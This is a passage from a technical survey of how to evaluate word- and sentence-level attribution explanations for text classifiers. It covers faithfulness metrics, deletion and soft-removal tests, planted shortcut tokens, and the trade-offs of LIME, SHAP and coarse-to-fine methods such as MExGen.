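In some of the benchmark's results, explanations agree well with people but score poorly on faithfulness. In Evidence Inference, a set of articles on clinical trials, the classifier has to infer whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. Attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with the human highlights, against 0.014 for random scores, but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. The classifier was weak, and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.046 on this dataset, but the film reviews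 show a milder version of the same pattern. Attention agreed with people better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280) and had lower comprehensiveness. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, LIME scored higher than attention on both measures, so agreement with people does not predict faithfulness in either direction.

Agreement also depends on the unit the annotators used. In most of the ERASER datasets they marked sentences, but in the film reviews they marked shorter passages. Suppose an annotator marks the whole second sentence of the hotel review and a method marks only "not helpful". Both of the method's words lie inside the human highlight, but they are only 2 of its 13 words, so the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.27. Under ERASER's other measure, a highlight matches only if the overlap is more than half of all the words covered by either highlight, so this one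 is a complete miss.

Agreement with people does carry information about the evidence used when a classifier first selects a passage and then predicts from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider these selected passages, or highlights, faithful by construction, and report only human agreement for them. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *B-cos LM* that both stages are neural networks, so we still can't see how the first selects the passage or how the second uses it. The highlight therefore shows which words reached the second stage, but not why the first stage chose them.

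### Matching the amount of text

The sentence highlight on the hotel review has more than four times the comprehensiveness of "not helpful", but it also removes 13 words instead of 2. Dividing by length reverses the ranking, with 0.10 per word for the phrase and 0.07 for the sentence. This correction is no fairer, because the first few words of evidence usually matter most. Sufficiency also cannot penalise a highlight for being too long, because marking the whole text always gives a value of zero.

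A fair comparison of word and sentence highlights has to keep the amount of text the same. The word method could mark its 13 highest-scoring words, to match the 13-word sentence. Even then, deleting 13 scattered words leaves fragments, whereas deleting a sentence leaves the other sentences intact. It therefore helps to compare a sentence highlight with deletions of random sentences of the same length, and a word highlight with deletions of the same number of random words. A highlight of either kind that does much better than its random counterpart has located some of the evidence the classifier used.

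DeYoung and colleagues ran into this difficulty with systems that predict from a selected passage. One system could pick any set of tokens, while another could pick only whole sentences. The first classified more accurately on the datasets where they could compare the two, and they suspected this was partly because of how much text each could select.

### Comparing different classifiers

Even when the amount of text is matched, scores are not comparable across classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* shows this with toy models, and a simpler example shows why. A four-word text contains two cues. Classifier A outputs 1 only if both cues are present, and classifier B outputs 1 if at least one is. For either classifier, an explanation that ranks the two cues first is perfect. If the words are deleted one at a time in that order, A's output falls to 0 at the first step and B's at the second. The drop from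 the original output, averaged over the four steps, is therefore 1.00 for A and 0.75 for B.

If the cues come last, the averages are 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. A score of 0.75 is the best possible result for B but lies halfway between worst and best for A. Rescaling each score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best order gets 1 makes the classifiers comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) introduces such a score, which still allows comparisons between methods on a single classifier. It concludes that the difference in range between classifiers casts doubt on comparisons across models in many influential studies. Finding the best and worst orders takes a lot of computation. The 19 words of the hotel review have about 120 million billion possible orders, so for longer texts the best and worst can only be approximated.

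Recent work still compares scores across models. Wang and colleagues converted BERT into a "B-cos" network, whose computation can be written exactly as a weighted sum of the token embeddings, with weights that depend on the text. The terms of the sum serve as attribution scores. On three datasets, their comprehensiveness was on average 14.6 percentage points higher than that of the best method applied to an ordinary BERT, but this figure compares two different classifiers. The average lead of 8.7 points over the best alternative on the same B-cos network is safer evidence.

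The same doubt applies to a result from El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained LegalBERT, an encoder for legal text, on human rights judgments, with and without an extra training penalty meant to reduce social bias. The penalty left classification performance unchanged but made the sufficiency of SHAP explanations worse in all five training runs and at all three highlight lengths. A control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Sufficiency alone cannot show whether the SHAP explanations became less faithful or the penalty produced a classifier that needs more of the text to predict a label.

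Deletion scores are also less informative when a method uses deletion to construct its explanations. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) explain an encoder's decision by comparing its internal activity on the text with its activity on 30 reference texts from other classes, which yields 30 sets of attribution scores. They then delete the top tokens of each set one by one, record the fall in probability, and average only the sets whose fall exceeds the mean by one standard deviation. The evaluation also deleted tokens, from 10 to 90% of the text, and their method's score was on average 1.30 times that of the closest competitor. Most of the competitors, such as raw attention, have no such selection step. Some of the lead probably comes from this step, and measuring how much would require a different type of test.

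### Deleted text is unlike training text

A more basic objection is that a classifier trained on complete hotel reviews has never had to label "not helpful" on its own, or a review with half its words missing. When the probability falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the unfamiliar form of the altered text. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, add that a classifier is unlikely to process a damaged sentence as it processed the original, so its response may reveal little about the original decision.

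Their remedy is to remove tokens partially. Zhao and Aletras set some of the numbers in each token's embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ to zero at random, depending on the token's attribution score $a_i$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad e_{i,d} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

The test keeps each number in a word's representation with probability $q_i$ and sets the rest to zero. If $a_i$ is the word's score, then $q_i = a_i$ for sufficiency and $q_i = 1 - a_i$ for comprehensiveness. For example, if "not" has a score of 0.8, it keeps about 80% of its numbers when testing sufficiency and about 20% when testing comprehensiveness. The procedure resembles dropout, a common training technique that also zeroes numbers at random. It needs no cut-off for the highlight, and it uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

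They also divide by the effect of blanking the entire input. With $\Delta$ for the fall in probability after partial removal and $\Delta_0$ for the fall with all embeddings at zero, their formulas simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}$$

where falls below zero count as zero. NC stands for normalised comprehensiveness and NS for normalised sufficiency, and higher is now better for both. The division does not put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, though. If blanking the hotel review gives a probability of 0.50, then $\Delta_0$ is 0.40, and deleting the second sentence outright gives 0.87 / 0.40, or about 2.2. The praise that remains pushes the classifier further from "negative" than a blank text would.

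Zhao and Aletras tested whether the soft scores are better by counting how often a real explanation got a better score than random numbers for the same text under each measure. They used five attribution methods on four tasks with BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa, which are all encoders. The real explanation scored better in 52.9% of cases with soft comprehensiveness and in 39.4% with the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% with the soft version and 34.9% with the ordinary one.

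The improvement is consistent, but the level is low, since guessing would give 50% if there were no ties. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, because two explanations that both fail to lower the probability both score zero, so the pair isn't counted as a preference for the real one. The comparison also assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than random numbers. If some are not, a good test would show no preference for them either. Partial removal also leaves the input unnatural, though less drastically so, because an embedding with a fifth of its numbers missing doesn't correspond to any word.

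### Fixing the amount retained in decoder models

Soft removal reintroduces the problem of unequal amounts of text, because the scores determine how much is kept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two other gradient methods kept between 18 and 21. Because random scores left more of the review in place, they also got a higher Soft-NS, 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for those four methods.

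Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores of a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Without a correction, the first keeps 30% of the text on average and the second keeps 60%. For a target of one half, $\alpha$ is about 0.46 for the first method and 1.4 for the second. The first method's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become roughly 0.95 and 0.35, and the second's scores of 0.9 and 0.5 become roughly 0.86 and 0.38. The order of the words stays the same, and both methods now keep half the text on average.

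Huang and Chan's test differs from Zhao and Aletras's in two further ways. First, each random draw either keeps or blanks a token's entire embedding, so the removal is soft only on average over many draws. This weakens the reply to the objection about unnatural inputs, and they acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from real text. Second, they measure the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so shifts among words that are not labels also count. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

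Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification and two text-generation datasets. For each text, they used 19 targets from 5% to 95%, took 15 random draws at each, and computed the area under the resulting curve. They compared nine sets of scores, including random scores and those from their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one, it barely beat DeepLIFT, 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, it scored 0.919 to DeepLIFT's 0.887, but only because of one dataset, BoolQ, where values exceeded 2. Averaged over the other four datasets, it scored 0.55, behind plain attention and a method called Value Zeroing at 0.57. No method led consistently on sufficiency.

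The comparison with random scores is more important for anyone who wants short highlights. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness on one model and the second highest on the other. Across the study, most methods did better than random only when the target was above one half, and a highlight of a few words corresponds to a target far below that. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the wrong words at the top. Either way, their results give little reason to trust the top few words that an attribution method picks for these two decoders.

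### Planting the evidence

All the tests so far infer the evidence from the classifier's reaction to damaged input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead trained classifiers to rely on words that they had planted, and then checked whether the attribution methods found them. A shortcut, in their sense, is a simple rule that works on the training data but is not expected to hold elsewhere. They built three kinds out of artificial tokens:

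- **Single token:** the token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-word versions imitate a fault that other researchers had found in BERT classifiers for film reviews. When a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignored the rest of the review. The number 3 alone does not indicate a bad review, and neither do the same words in another order.

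To plant a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues drew a text from an existing dataset, inserted special tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. The special tokens did not occur in the original data, so no original example contradicted the shortcut. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, which kept the classifier from treating every text with a special token as a separate category. The base datasets were SST2, the longer IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

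They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the BERT and LSTM models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict the label, so the classifiers must have used the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

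The main measure was precision: the share of the top-scoring tokens that belonged to the shortcut, counting one token for the single-token shortcut and two for the others. These are the results on IMDB for a selection of settings:

| Method and setting | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
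| Gradient, mean of its coordinates | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, logits, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients, probabilities, padding reference | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

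For BERT, the length of the gradient vector worked best on all three datasets. Averaging the vector's coordinates instead gave very poor results, probably because positive and negative values cancel. Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the reference input, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME improved a good deal between 100 and 1,000 samples and only slightly after that. It also worked better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it deleted them. The mask token did worse in most settings, and Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the token does not appear when BERT is trained on the classification task. If so, unnatural inputs are a problem for the explanation methods as well as the tests.

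A method's success at finding single words did not reliably predict its success at finding pairs. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input found the single token in every text, but its precision was only 0.35 when the label depended on a token and its context. A precision of about one half on a two-token shortcut often means that the method found one token and missed the other. The lower the method ranks the missing token, the longer a highlight must be to include both. When tokens in the toxicity data were ranked by gradient length, a reader had to go through 26 tokens on average to cover both parts of the context shortcut for the LSTM, but only 2 for BERT.

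An explanation can highlight both tokens without showing how they determine the label. With the ordered pair, the label depends on which token comes first, so a text with "#0" first and a text with "#1" first can have identical highlights and opposite labels. A precision of 1.00 therefore means only that the method located the evidence.

The correct answer is known in this test, but the evidence is artificial tokens that completely determine the label, whereas real evidence is weaker and spread over more words. Each result also comes from a single training run on a two-label English task, with models that are now old. Because the planted evidence consists of individual tokens, the test suits methods that score tokens and cannot show whether sentence scores would have been more useful. Its ranking of methods also differs from ERASER's, where LIME generally did better than gradients. The classifiers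 and gradient settings differed, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to choose a method based on one test.

### Joining texts with different labels

Known evidence can also be a whole passage. Wang and colleagues joined segments with different labels, such as a sports report and a technology report, and computed attribution scores for each label. They measured what share of the positive scores for "sports" fell in the sports segment, did the same for "technology", and averaged the two shares. The idea comes from the hybrid documents of Poerner and colleagues (2018), who only checked where the highest score fell. Wang and colleagues also fixed the segment length at 50 tokens for news, 256 for film reviews and 25 for social media posts labelled for hate speech. They randomised the order of the segments and used only those that the classifier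 labelled correctly with at least 75% confidence.

Attention weights score exactly 50% on this test, because they are the same for both labels, and whatever share one segment gains the other loses. The results for an ordinary BERT and for the B-cos version were:

| Method | News | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ordinary BERT | 45% | 49% | 47% |
| LIME, ordinary BERT | 80% | 60% | 58% |
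| Sampled Shapley values, ordinary BERT | 83% | 71% | 67% |
| B-cos scores, B-cos BERT | 88% | 70% | 78% |

Gradient times input did no better than attention, which agrees with its poor results for BERT in the planted-word test. Sampled Shapley values did slightly better than the B-cos scores on film reviews, so the B-cos network's advantage is less consistent here than for comprehensiveness.

The segment test uses real sentences and deletes nothing, although a text that changes subject halfway is unusual. A high score doesn't show which words within the segment mattered, since a method that marked only commas in the sports report would get full credit for "sports". Checking the segment is most of what a reader needs when an explanation points to sentences or paragraphs. A two-word highlight is much more specific, and only a test with known words can confirm it.

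## Do longer texts need larger units of explanation?

LIME and SHAP remove units from a text in many combinations and run the classifier on what remains. A text with $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets, so every extra word doubles the number of combinations. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, give figures for SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. These are the averages per passage:

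| Unit | Number of units | Subsets | Share covered by 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 137.7 | 2.8 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10⁻³⁹ % |
| Sentence | 5.1 | 34 | 58% |

Partly for this reason, they propose sentences as the unit for texts of this length.

The subset counts exaggerate the difference, because LIME doesn't need to try every subset. It fits one coefficient for each distinct word or sentence, plus a constant, so it needs at least 101 samples to score 100 distinct words and at least six to score five sentences. Each additional distinct word raises this minimum by one, but doubles the number of subsets. With 20 samples, LIME can determine five sentence scores but not 100 word scores, because many different sets of word scores would fit the samples equally well.

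LIME's default of 5,000 samples is far above either minimum, but it may still be too few if the classifier's output varies a lot in ways that a linear model cannot represent. Interactions between words cause such variation, which acts as noise in the scores.

### LIME with different numbers of samples

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations change when neither the text nor the classifier does. They explained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared each result with the explanation from the default 5,000:

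| Dataset | Average tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in short texts | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The long reviews had the least stable explanations, which Burger and colleagues attribute to longer texts needing more samples. However, explanations for the shortest texts were slightly less stable than those for the symptom descriptions, so stability does not fall steadily with length. The datasets differ in task and in number of labels (2, 21 and 2), and either difference could affect the result. Some instability would remain at a fixed sample size, because LIME randomly chooses which words to remove.

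Below about 4,000 samples, small changes in the number of samples made a large difference for film reviews. In later experiments, Burger and colleagues used 4,500 samples for film reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for the gender-bias texts. This is a useful precedent for keeping words as the unit in a text of a few hundred words.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) proves that LIME's scores settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. The number of samples the proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words in the text, so doubling the distinct words multiplies the required samples by 512. This worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to ordinary use. In the paper's experiments, on texts with 29 and 35 distinct words, the default 5,000 samples gave scores close to the predicted values.

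### Word scores shrink in longer texts

Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out what LIME's scores should be for simple classifiers. One type is a linear model that uses TF-IDF values, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The TF-IDF value of a word is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection the text comes from. In the version that LIME's software uses, the value of word $j$ is

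$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number that contain the word. The denominator scales the values so that their squares add up to 1.

The linear model multiplies each value by a coefficient $\lambda_j$ and adds the results. For such a model, LIME's score for a word is approximately

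$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

The factor is greater than 1 because deleting other words shrinks the denominator, which raises the values of the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for the case where LIME weights all its samples nearly equally, but the formula also matched their experiment with the default setting.

The denominator also makes scores depend on length. If a text has $d$ distinct words with equal values, each value is $1/\sqrt{d}$. A word with a coefficient of 1 then scores about 0.27 in a text with 25 distinct words and 0.07 in a text with 400. The ranking of the words stays the same. The smaller score is accurate, since each word contributes less to this classifier's output in the longer text. But a program that highlights every word scoring above 0.1 would mark this word only in the short text.

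Small scores are also harder to distinguish from sampling noise. An error of 0.05 leaves a score of 0.27 clearly positive but is nearly as large as a score of 0.07. The factor of 1.36 doesn't apply to BERT, which doesn't use TF-IDF values, but Shapley values have a similar problem with any classifier. They add up to the difference between two outputs, so if that difference stays the same, the average score per word falls as the number of words rises.

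### What deletion does to the text

Rychener and colleagues' second argument for sentences is that altered texts are unlike the training data, an objection also raised against deletion tests. In their example, a sentiment classifier makes errors only on texts without a verb. If "The food was nice" is explained by deleting words, these errors would affect the explanation, even though the original sentence has a verb.

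To test whether real encoders react to missing words, they made two altered versions of each of 10,000 SQuAD passages, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of random words. They then compared BERT's embeddings of the classification token, a special token often used to summarize the whole text. They measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. The distance from the original texts was 4.1 for deleted sentences and 8.6 for deleted words.

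Removing a sentence's worth of scattered words is drastic, so in a second experiment they deleted only five words. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the embeddings of altered passages from those of original ones. Guessing would be right half the time. For BERT on Wikipedia text, the random forest was right 81% of the time when five words were missing and 57% of the time when a sentence was missing. Results were similar for Amazon reviews, New York Times articles and Reddit comments, and for the encoders DistilBERT and ELECTRA. RoBERTa was a partial exception, because the random forest also classified 70 to 76% of its embeddings correctly when a sentence was missing.

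These results support the objection that deleting words produces unnatural input, but they don't measure how much this harms explanations. An embedding can change noticeably while the label stays correct. Length also matters less here than in the sampling argument, since five missing words were easy to detect in passages that average well over 100 words.

### Finding the sentence that contains the answer

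Rychener and colleagues tested the effect on explanations with their method, GUTEK, which scores sentences directly. It removes single sentences first, then pairs, and fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs. With ten samples, it can remove each sentence of a five-sentence passage individually and also remove some of the ten possible pairs.

They used QUACKIE, a benchmark they had built from question-answering data. The classifier has to decide whether a passage answers a question, and the sentence that contains the answer counts as the correct explanation. This avoids asking people which words seem important, but it assumes that the classifier relies on that sentence.

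The main measure is the overlap between the sentence an explanation selects and the answer sentence. QUACKIE includes two classifiers, one labelled "Classif" and the other "QA". LIME and the gradient method score words or tokens, so the benchmark adds up the scores within each sentence:

| Method on SQuAD | Samples | Overlap, "Classif" | Overlap, "QA" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
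| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| Gradients | None | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Random scores | None | 24.64 | 25.38 |

GUTEK found the answer sentence far more often than LIME did, even when LIME had ten times as many samples. When Rychener and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples on part of the data, GUTEK still did better. A second measure, based on how highly the answer sentence ranks, showed the same pattern.

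The third measure divides the square of the answer sentence's score by the variance of the other sentences' scores. LIME did about as well as GUTEK on it, with 39.23 against 39.48 for "Classif" with ten samples each. Random scores got 37.70, so the measure hardly distinguishes a good explanation from a useless one, and the near tie is not evidence in LIME's favour.

The benchmark suits GUTEK because the correct answer is always a whole sentence, so a method that finds the exact words in that sentence gets no extra credit. Ten samples are also very few for a method that has to score more than 100 words.

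The gradient results weaken the case that word units themselves are the problem. For the "QA" classifier, gradients scored slightly higher than GUTEK with ten samples on SQuAD and also had higher overlap on the benchmark's other four text sources. For "Classif", GUTEK led by 14 to 19 points on all five. Token scores that aren't obtained by deleting words can therefore locate the right sentence in a passage of this length, at least for some classifiers. LIME's poor results come at least partly from its sampling.

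### Repeating the explanation

Zafar and colleagues compared tokens and sentences as units of explanation on three datasets, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. The models classified film reviews by sentiment (IMDB), medical abstracts into five groups of diseases (Medical), and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral (Wiki). In the main experiments, they used SHAP and scored sentences by removing them directly.

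Their three tests each compare the top 25% of units in two explanations of the same text. The overlap is the number of units that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either.

- **Retrained model:** They trained the same model twice from different random starting weights. The two versions gave nearly identical labels on IMDB and Wiki, so their explanations should agree.
- **Untrained model:** They replaced the weights of the layers after the encoder with random ones. The explanations should now differ from those of the trained model.
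- **Repeated SHAP:** They ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. The explanations should agree.

The table gives the median overlap for sentences minus the overlap for tokens, in percentage points. The ranges cover the four models.

| Dataset | Words | Sentences | Retrained (higher is better) | Untrained (lower is better) | Repeated SHAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 232 | 10 | 5 to 22 | −17 to 14 | 62 to 67 |
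| Medical | 184 | 8 | 9 to 17 | −17 to 2 | 25 to 65 |
| Wiki | 2,603 | 117 | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | 12 to 36 |

Sentences did better in most cases, but on Wiki, which has by far the longest texts, tokens were more stable after retraining for all four models. If length alone made larger units preferable, sentences should have had their greatest advantage on Wiki.

Some of the advantage on shorter texts may come from having so few units. For BERT on IMDB, the top sentences of the two trained models were identical in 53% of reviews, while the top tokens never matched completely. The top sentences of the trained and untrained models had nothing in common in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens.

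Suppose that two explanations of a ten-sentence review each choose their top quarter of sentences, two or three, at random. With two, they have no sentence in common 62% of the time, and with three, 29% of the time. The reported 49% lies between these figures, which fits the desired result that the untrained model's ranking is unrelated to the trained model's. But it does not show that sentences are better than tokens, because two random choices of 58 words out of 232 would almost always overlap.

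The average overlap changes much less. By chance it is about 14% for the 58 words, 14% for two sentences and 20% for three. Using fewer units therefore mainly makes complete matches and complete misses more common. This affects the medians in the table. The median for two random sentences out of ten is zero, compared with 14% for words, so random choices would give sentences an apparent advantage of 14 points in the untrained-model test. Three of the four models had an advantage of 11 to 17 points on IMDB.

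The result for retrained models is stronger. Random choices would match completely only 1 or 2% of the time in a ten-sentence review, far below 53%. They would match more often in shorter reviews (25% of the time with four sentences, when each explanation picks one), but short reviews probably don't explain the whole difference.

The advantage with repeated SHAP was large because SHAP could cover nearly every subset of a short review's sentences in each run, so little could vary between runs. It used 2,048 samples plus two for each unit, or 2,068 for a ten-sentence review, which has only 1,024 subsets. A text with 117 sentences has far too many subsets to cover this way, and the advantage there was smaller.

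Zafar and colleagues also calculated sentence scores by adding up SHAP's token scores. The advantage in repeated runs then mostly disappeared, with differences of −5 to 0 points on IMDB and −17 to 8 on Wiki. SHAP has fewer units to sample when it removes whole sentences, which reduces noise in a way that adding up token scores does not.

### What larger units cost in precision

In a further test, Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units until the label changed and recorded how much of the text they had removed. With SHAP and BERT, the averages were:

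| Dataset | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 15% | 61% |
| Medical | 25% | 55% |
| Wiki | 38% | 57% |

Removing a sentence also removes words that don't influence the label, so more text must be deleted when the unit is a sentence. The extra deletion was smallest on Wiki. One reason may be that an average sentence is about a tenth of an IMDB review but less than 1% of a Wiki article, so selecting whole sentences is much more precise in a long text. This result supports using larger units in longer texts better than the retraining test does. However, the figures for tokens may be too favourable, because deleting scattered tokens can change a label by making the text unreadable.

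### Do sentences help people classify a text?

Zafar and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to label IMDB reviews and Wiki articles. Each person labelled 50 texts and saw either no highlighting, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights came from the BERT classifier. The researchers limited them to 10% of the text and cut off sentences that exceeded this limit.

| Dataset | Highlighting | Accuracy | Time for 50 texts |
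|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | None | 87% | 2,111 seconds |
| IMDB | Words | 80% | 2,084 seconds |
| IMDB | Sentences | 84% | 2,104 seconds |
| Wiki | None | 62% | 2,292 seconds |
| Wiki | Words | 61% | 3,134 seconds |
| Wiki | Sentences | 65% | 2,047 seconds |

People were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both datasets. On Wiki they were also faster, taking about 41 seconds per article instead of 63. On IMDB, however, they did best with no highlighting. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when the task is hard.

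The study describes the advantage of sentences over words as significant, but its tests do not support this. The p-values were 0.03 for IMDB and 0.10 for Wiki, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons. The tests also treated each person's 50 labels as independent observations, which tends to make p-values too small. The difference in time on Wiki is large, but it comes from 12 people who saw words and 15 who saw sentences, and times varied widely within both groups. The study gives a reason to try sentence highlights on long, difficult texts and to compare them with no highlights.

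### Words for short texts

Short texts give little reason to use sentences as the units of explanation. A ten-word text has only 1,024 subsets of words, so all of them can be tested. If the text is a single sentence, a sentence-level explanation can only assign the whole result to the whole text. Dividing the two-sentence hotel review into sentences helps little, because the second sentence's score does not separate the complaint about the staff from the hour's wait.

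Rychener and colleagues also prefer words for tweets and other short texts, where they expect the words to depend less on one another. They suggest paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend strongly on each other. They tested neither suggestion, and words in short texts can depend strongly on each other, as in "not good".

### From sentences to words

A long text doesn't have to have the same unit throughout. Coarse-to-fine search scores large units first and then divides only the most important ones. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, developed a version called MExGen:

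1. Split the text into paragraphs or sentences and score each one.
2. Choose a few high-scoring units, either automatically or by hand.
3. Divide these into phrases or words and leave the other units whole.
4. Score the new mixture of units.

Leave-one-out on words needs about 2,600 runs for an average Wiki article of 2,603 words. Scoring the article's 117 sentences instead takes 117 runs. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words then leaves 114 sentences and about 67 words, which take another 181 runs to score. This totals about 300 runs and still gives word scores where they seem most useful.

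MExGen can also use versions of SHAP and LIME whose computation grows in proportion to the number of units. The SHAP version removes a unit only in combination with its near neighbours. The LIME version limits the number of samples to a small multiple of the number of units, such as ten times as many, and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered texts closer to the original.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarization and question answering, with models from 306 million to 20 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance and measured how much the output changed. The LIME version of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP, which gives clusters of tokens a shared score, in all five combinations of model and dataset. The largest lead was 14.7 against 10.7 and the smallest was 31.7 against 30.7. The two methods differ in both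 their units and how they calculate scores, so the comparison does not show how much searching from coarse to fine helps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, who showed no significant preference between sentence-level and multi-level explanations.

The search may also miss important words in units that didn't score highest at the first stage, as Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa*. If a hotel guest complains about noise in two separate sentences, for example, leave-one-out undervalues the repeated evidence, so the search may divide neither sentence. The method also doesn't prevent unnatural input, because the second stage still deletes individual words. Rychener and colleagues made this objection to two-stage searches in general.

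In 2020, Chen, Zheng and Ji published HEDGE, a method that explains text classifications by repeatedly splitting the text into smaller parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list it as suitable for long inputs, but Boyle and colleagues write that it struggles with them.

Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets the user choose the units and then estimates their Shapley values. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to answer yes or no when asked if it would recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish was steak tartare, and the customer did not eat raw meat. The two sentences containing these facts scored highest. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest, and the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This score measures how the answer changes as units are removed or restored. The changes are plotted against the share of words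 affected, so larger units gain no automatic advantage.

The example shows what a second, finer stage can add, but it is a single case, and the user chose the phrases after seeing the sentence scores. Boyle and colleagues also asked four experts to compare explanations for several kinds of task, including long-form text comprehension. The experts preferred explanations with human-chosen units 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. These preferences reflect how helpful the explanations seemed, and four experts can give only a first indication.

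*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) later applied the same search to decoder models, running MExGen on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B as they answered questions about SQuAD passages. MExGen scored the sentences, split only the highest-scoring one into words, and scored the units again. This is practical for passages this short, but in a contract or a patient's full record, a single sentence may hold only part of the evidence.

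### Documents that exceed the model's limit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so it cannot process a very long document whole. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a method for shortening prompts, splits the document into sentences and passes each one separately through a BERT or RoBERTa classifier. It scores the tokens within each sentence, then puts the scores back in their original order. An optional weight for each sentence can raise or lower its tokens' scores.

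This procedure gives word-level scores for a document of any length, but the classifier never processes two sentences together, so the scores cannot reflect interactions between them. In the earlier refund example, neither "I want my money back" nor "The order never arrived" meets the classifier's condition on its own, so every word would score zero.

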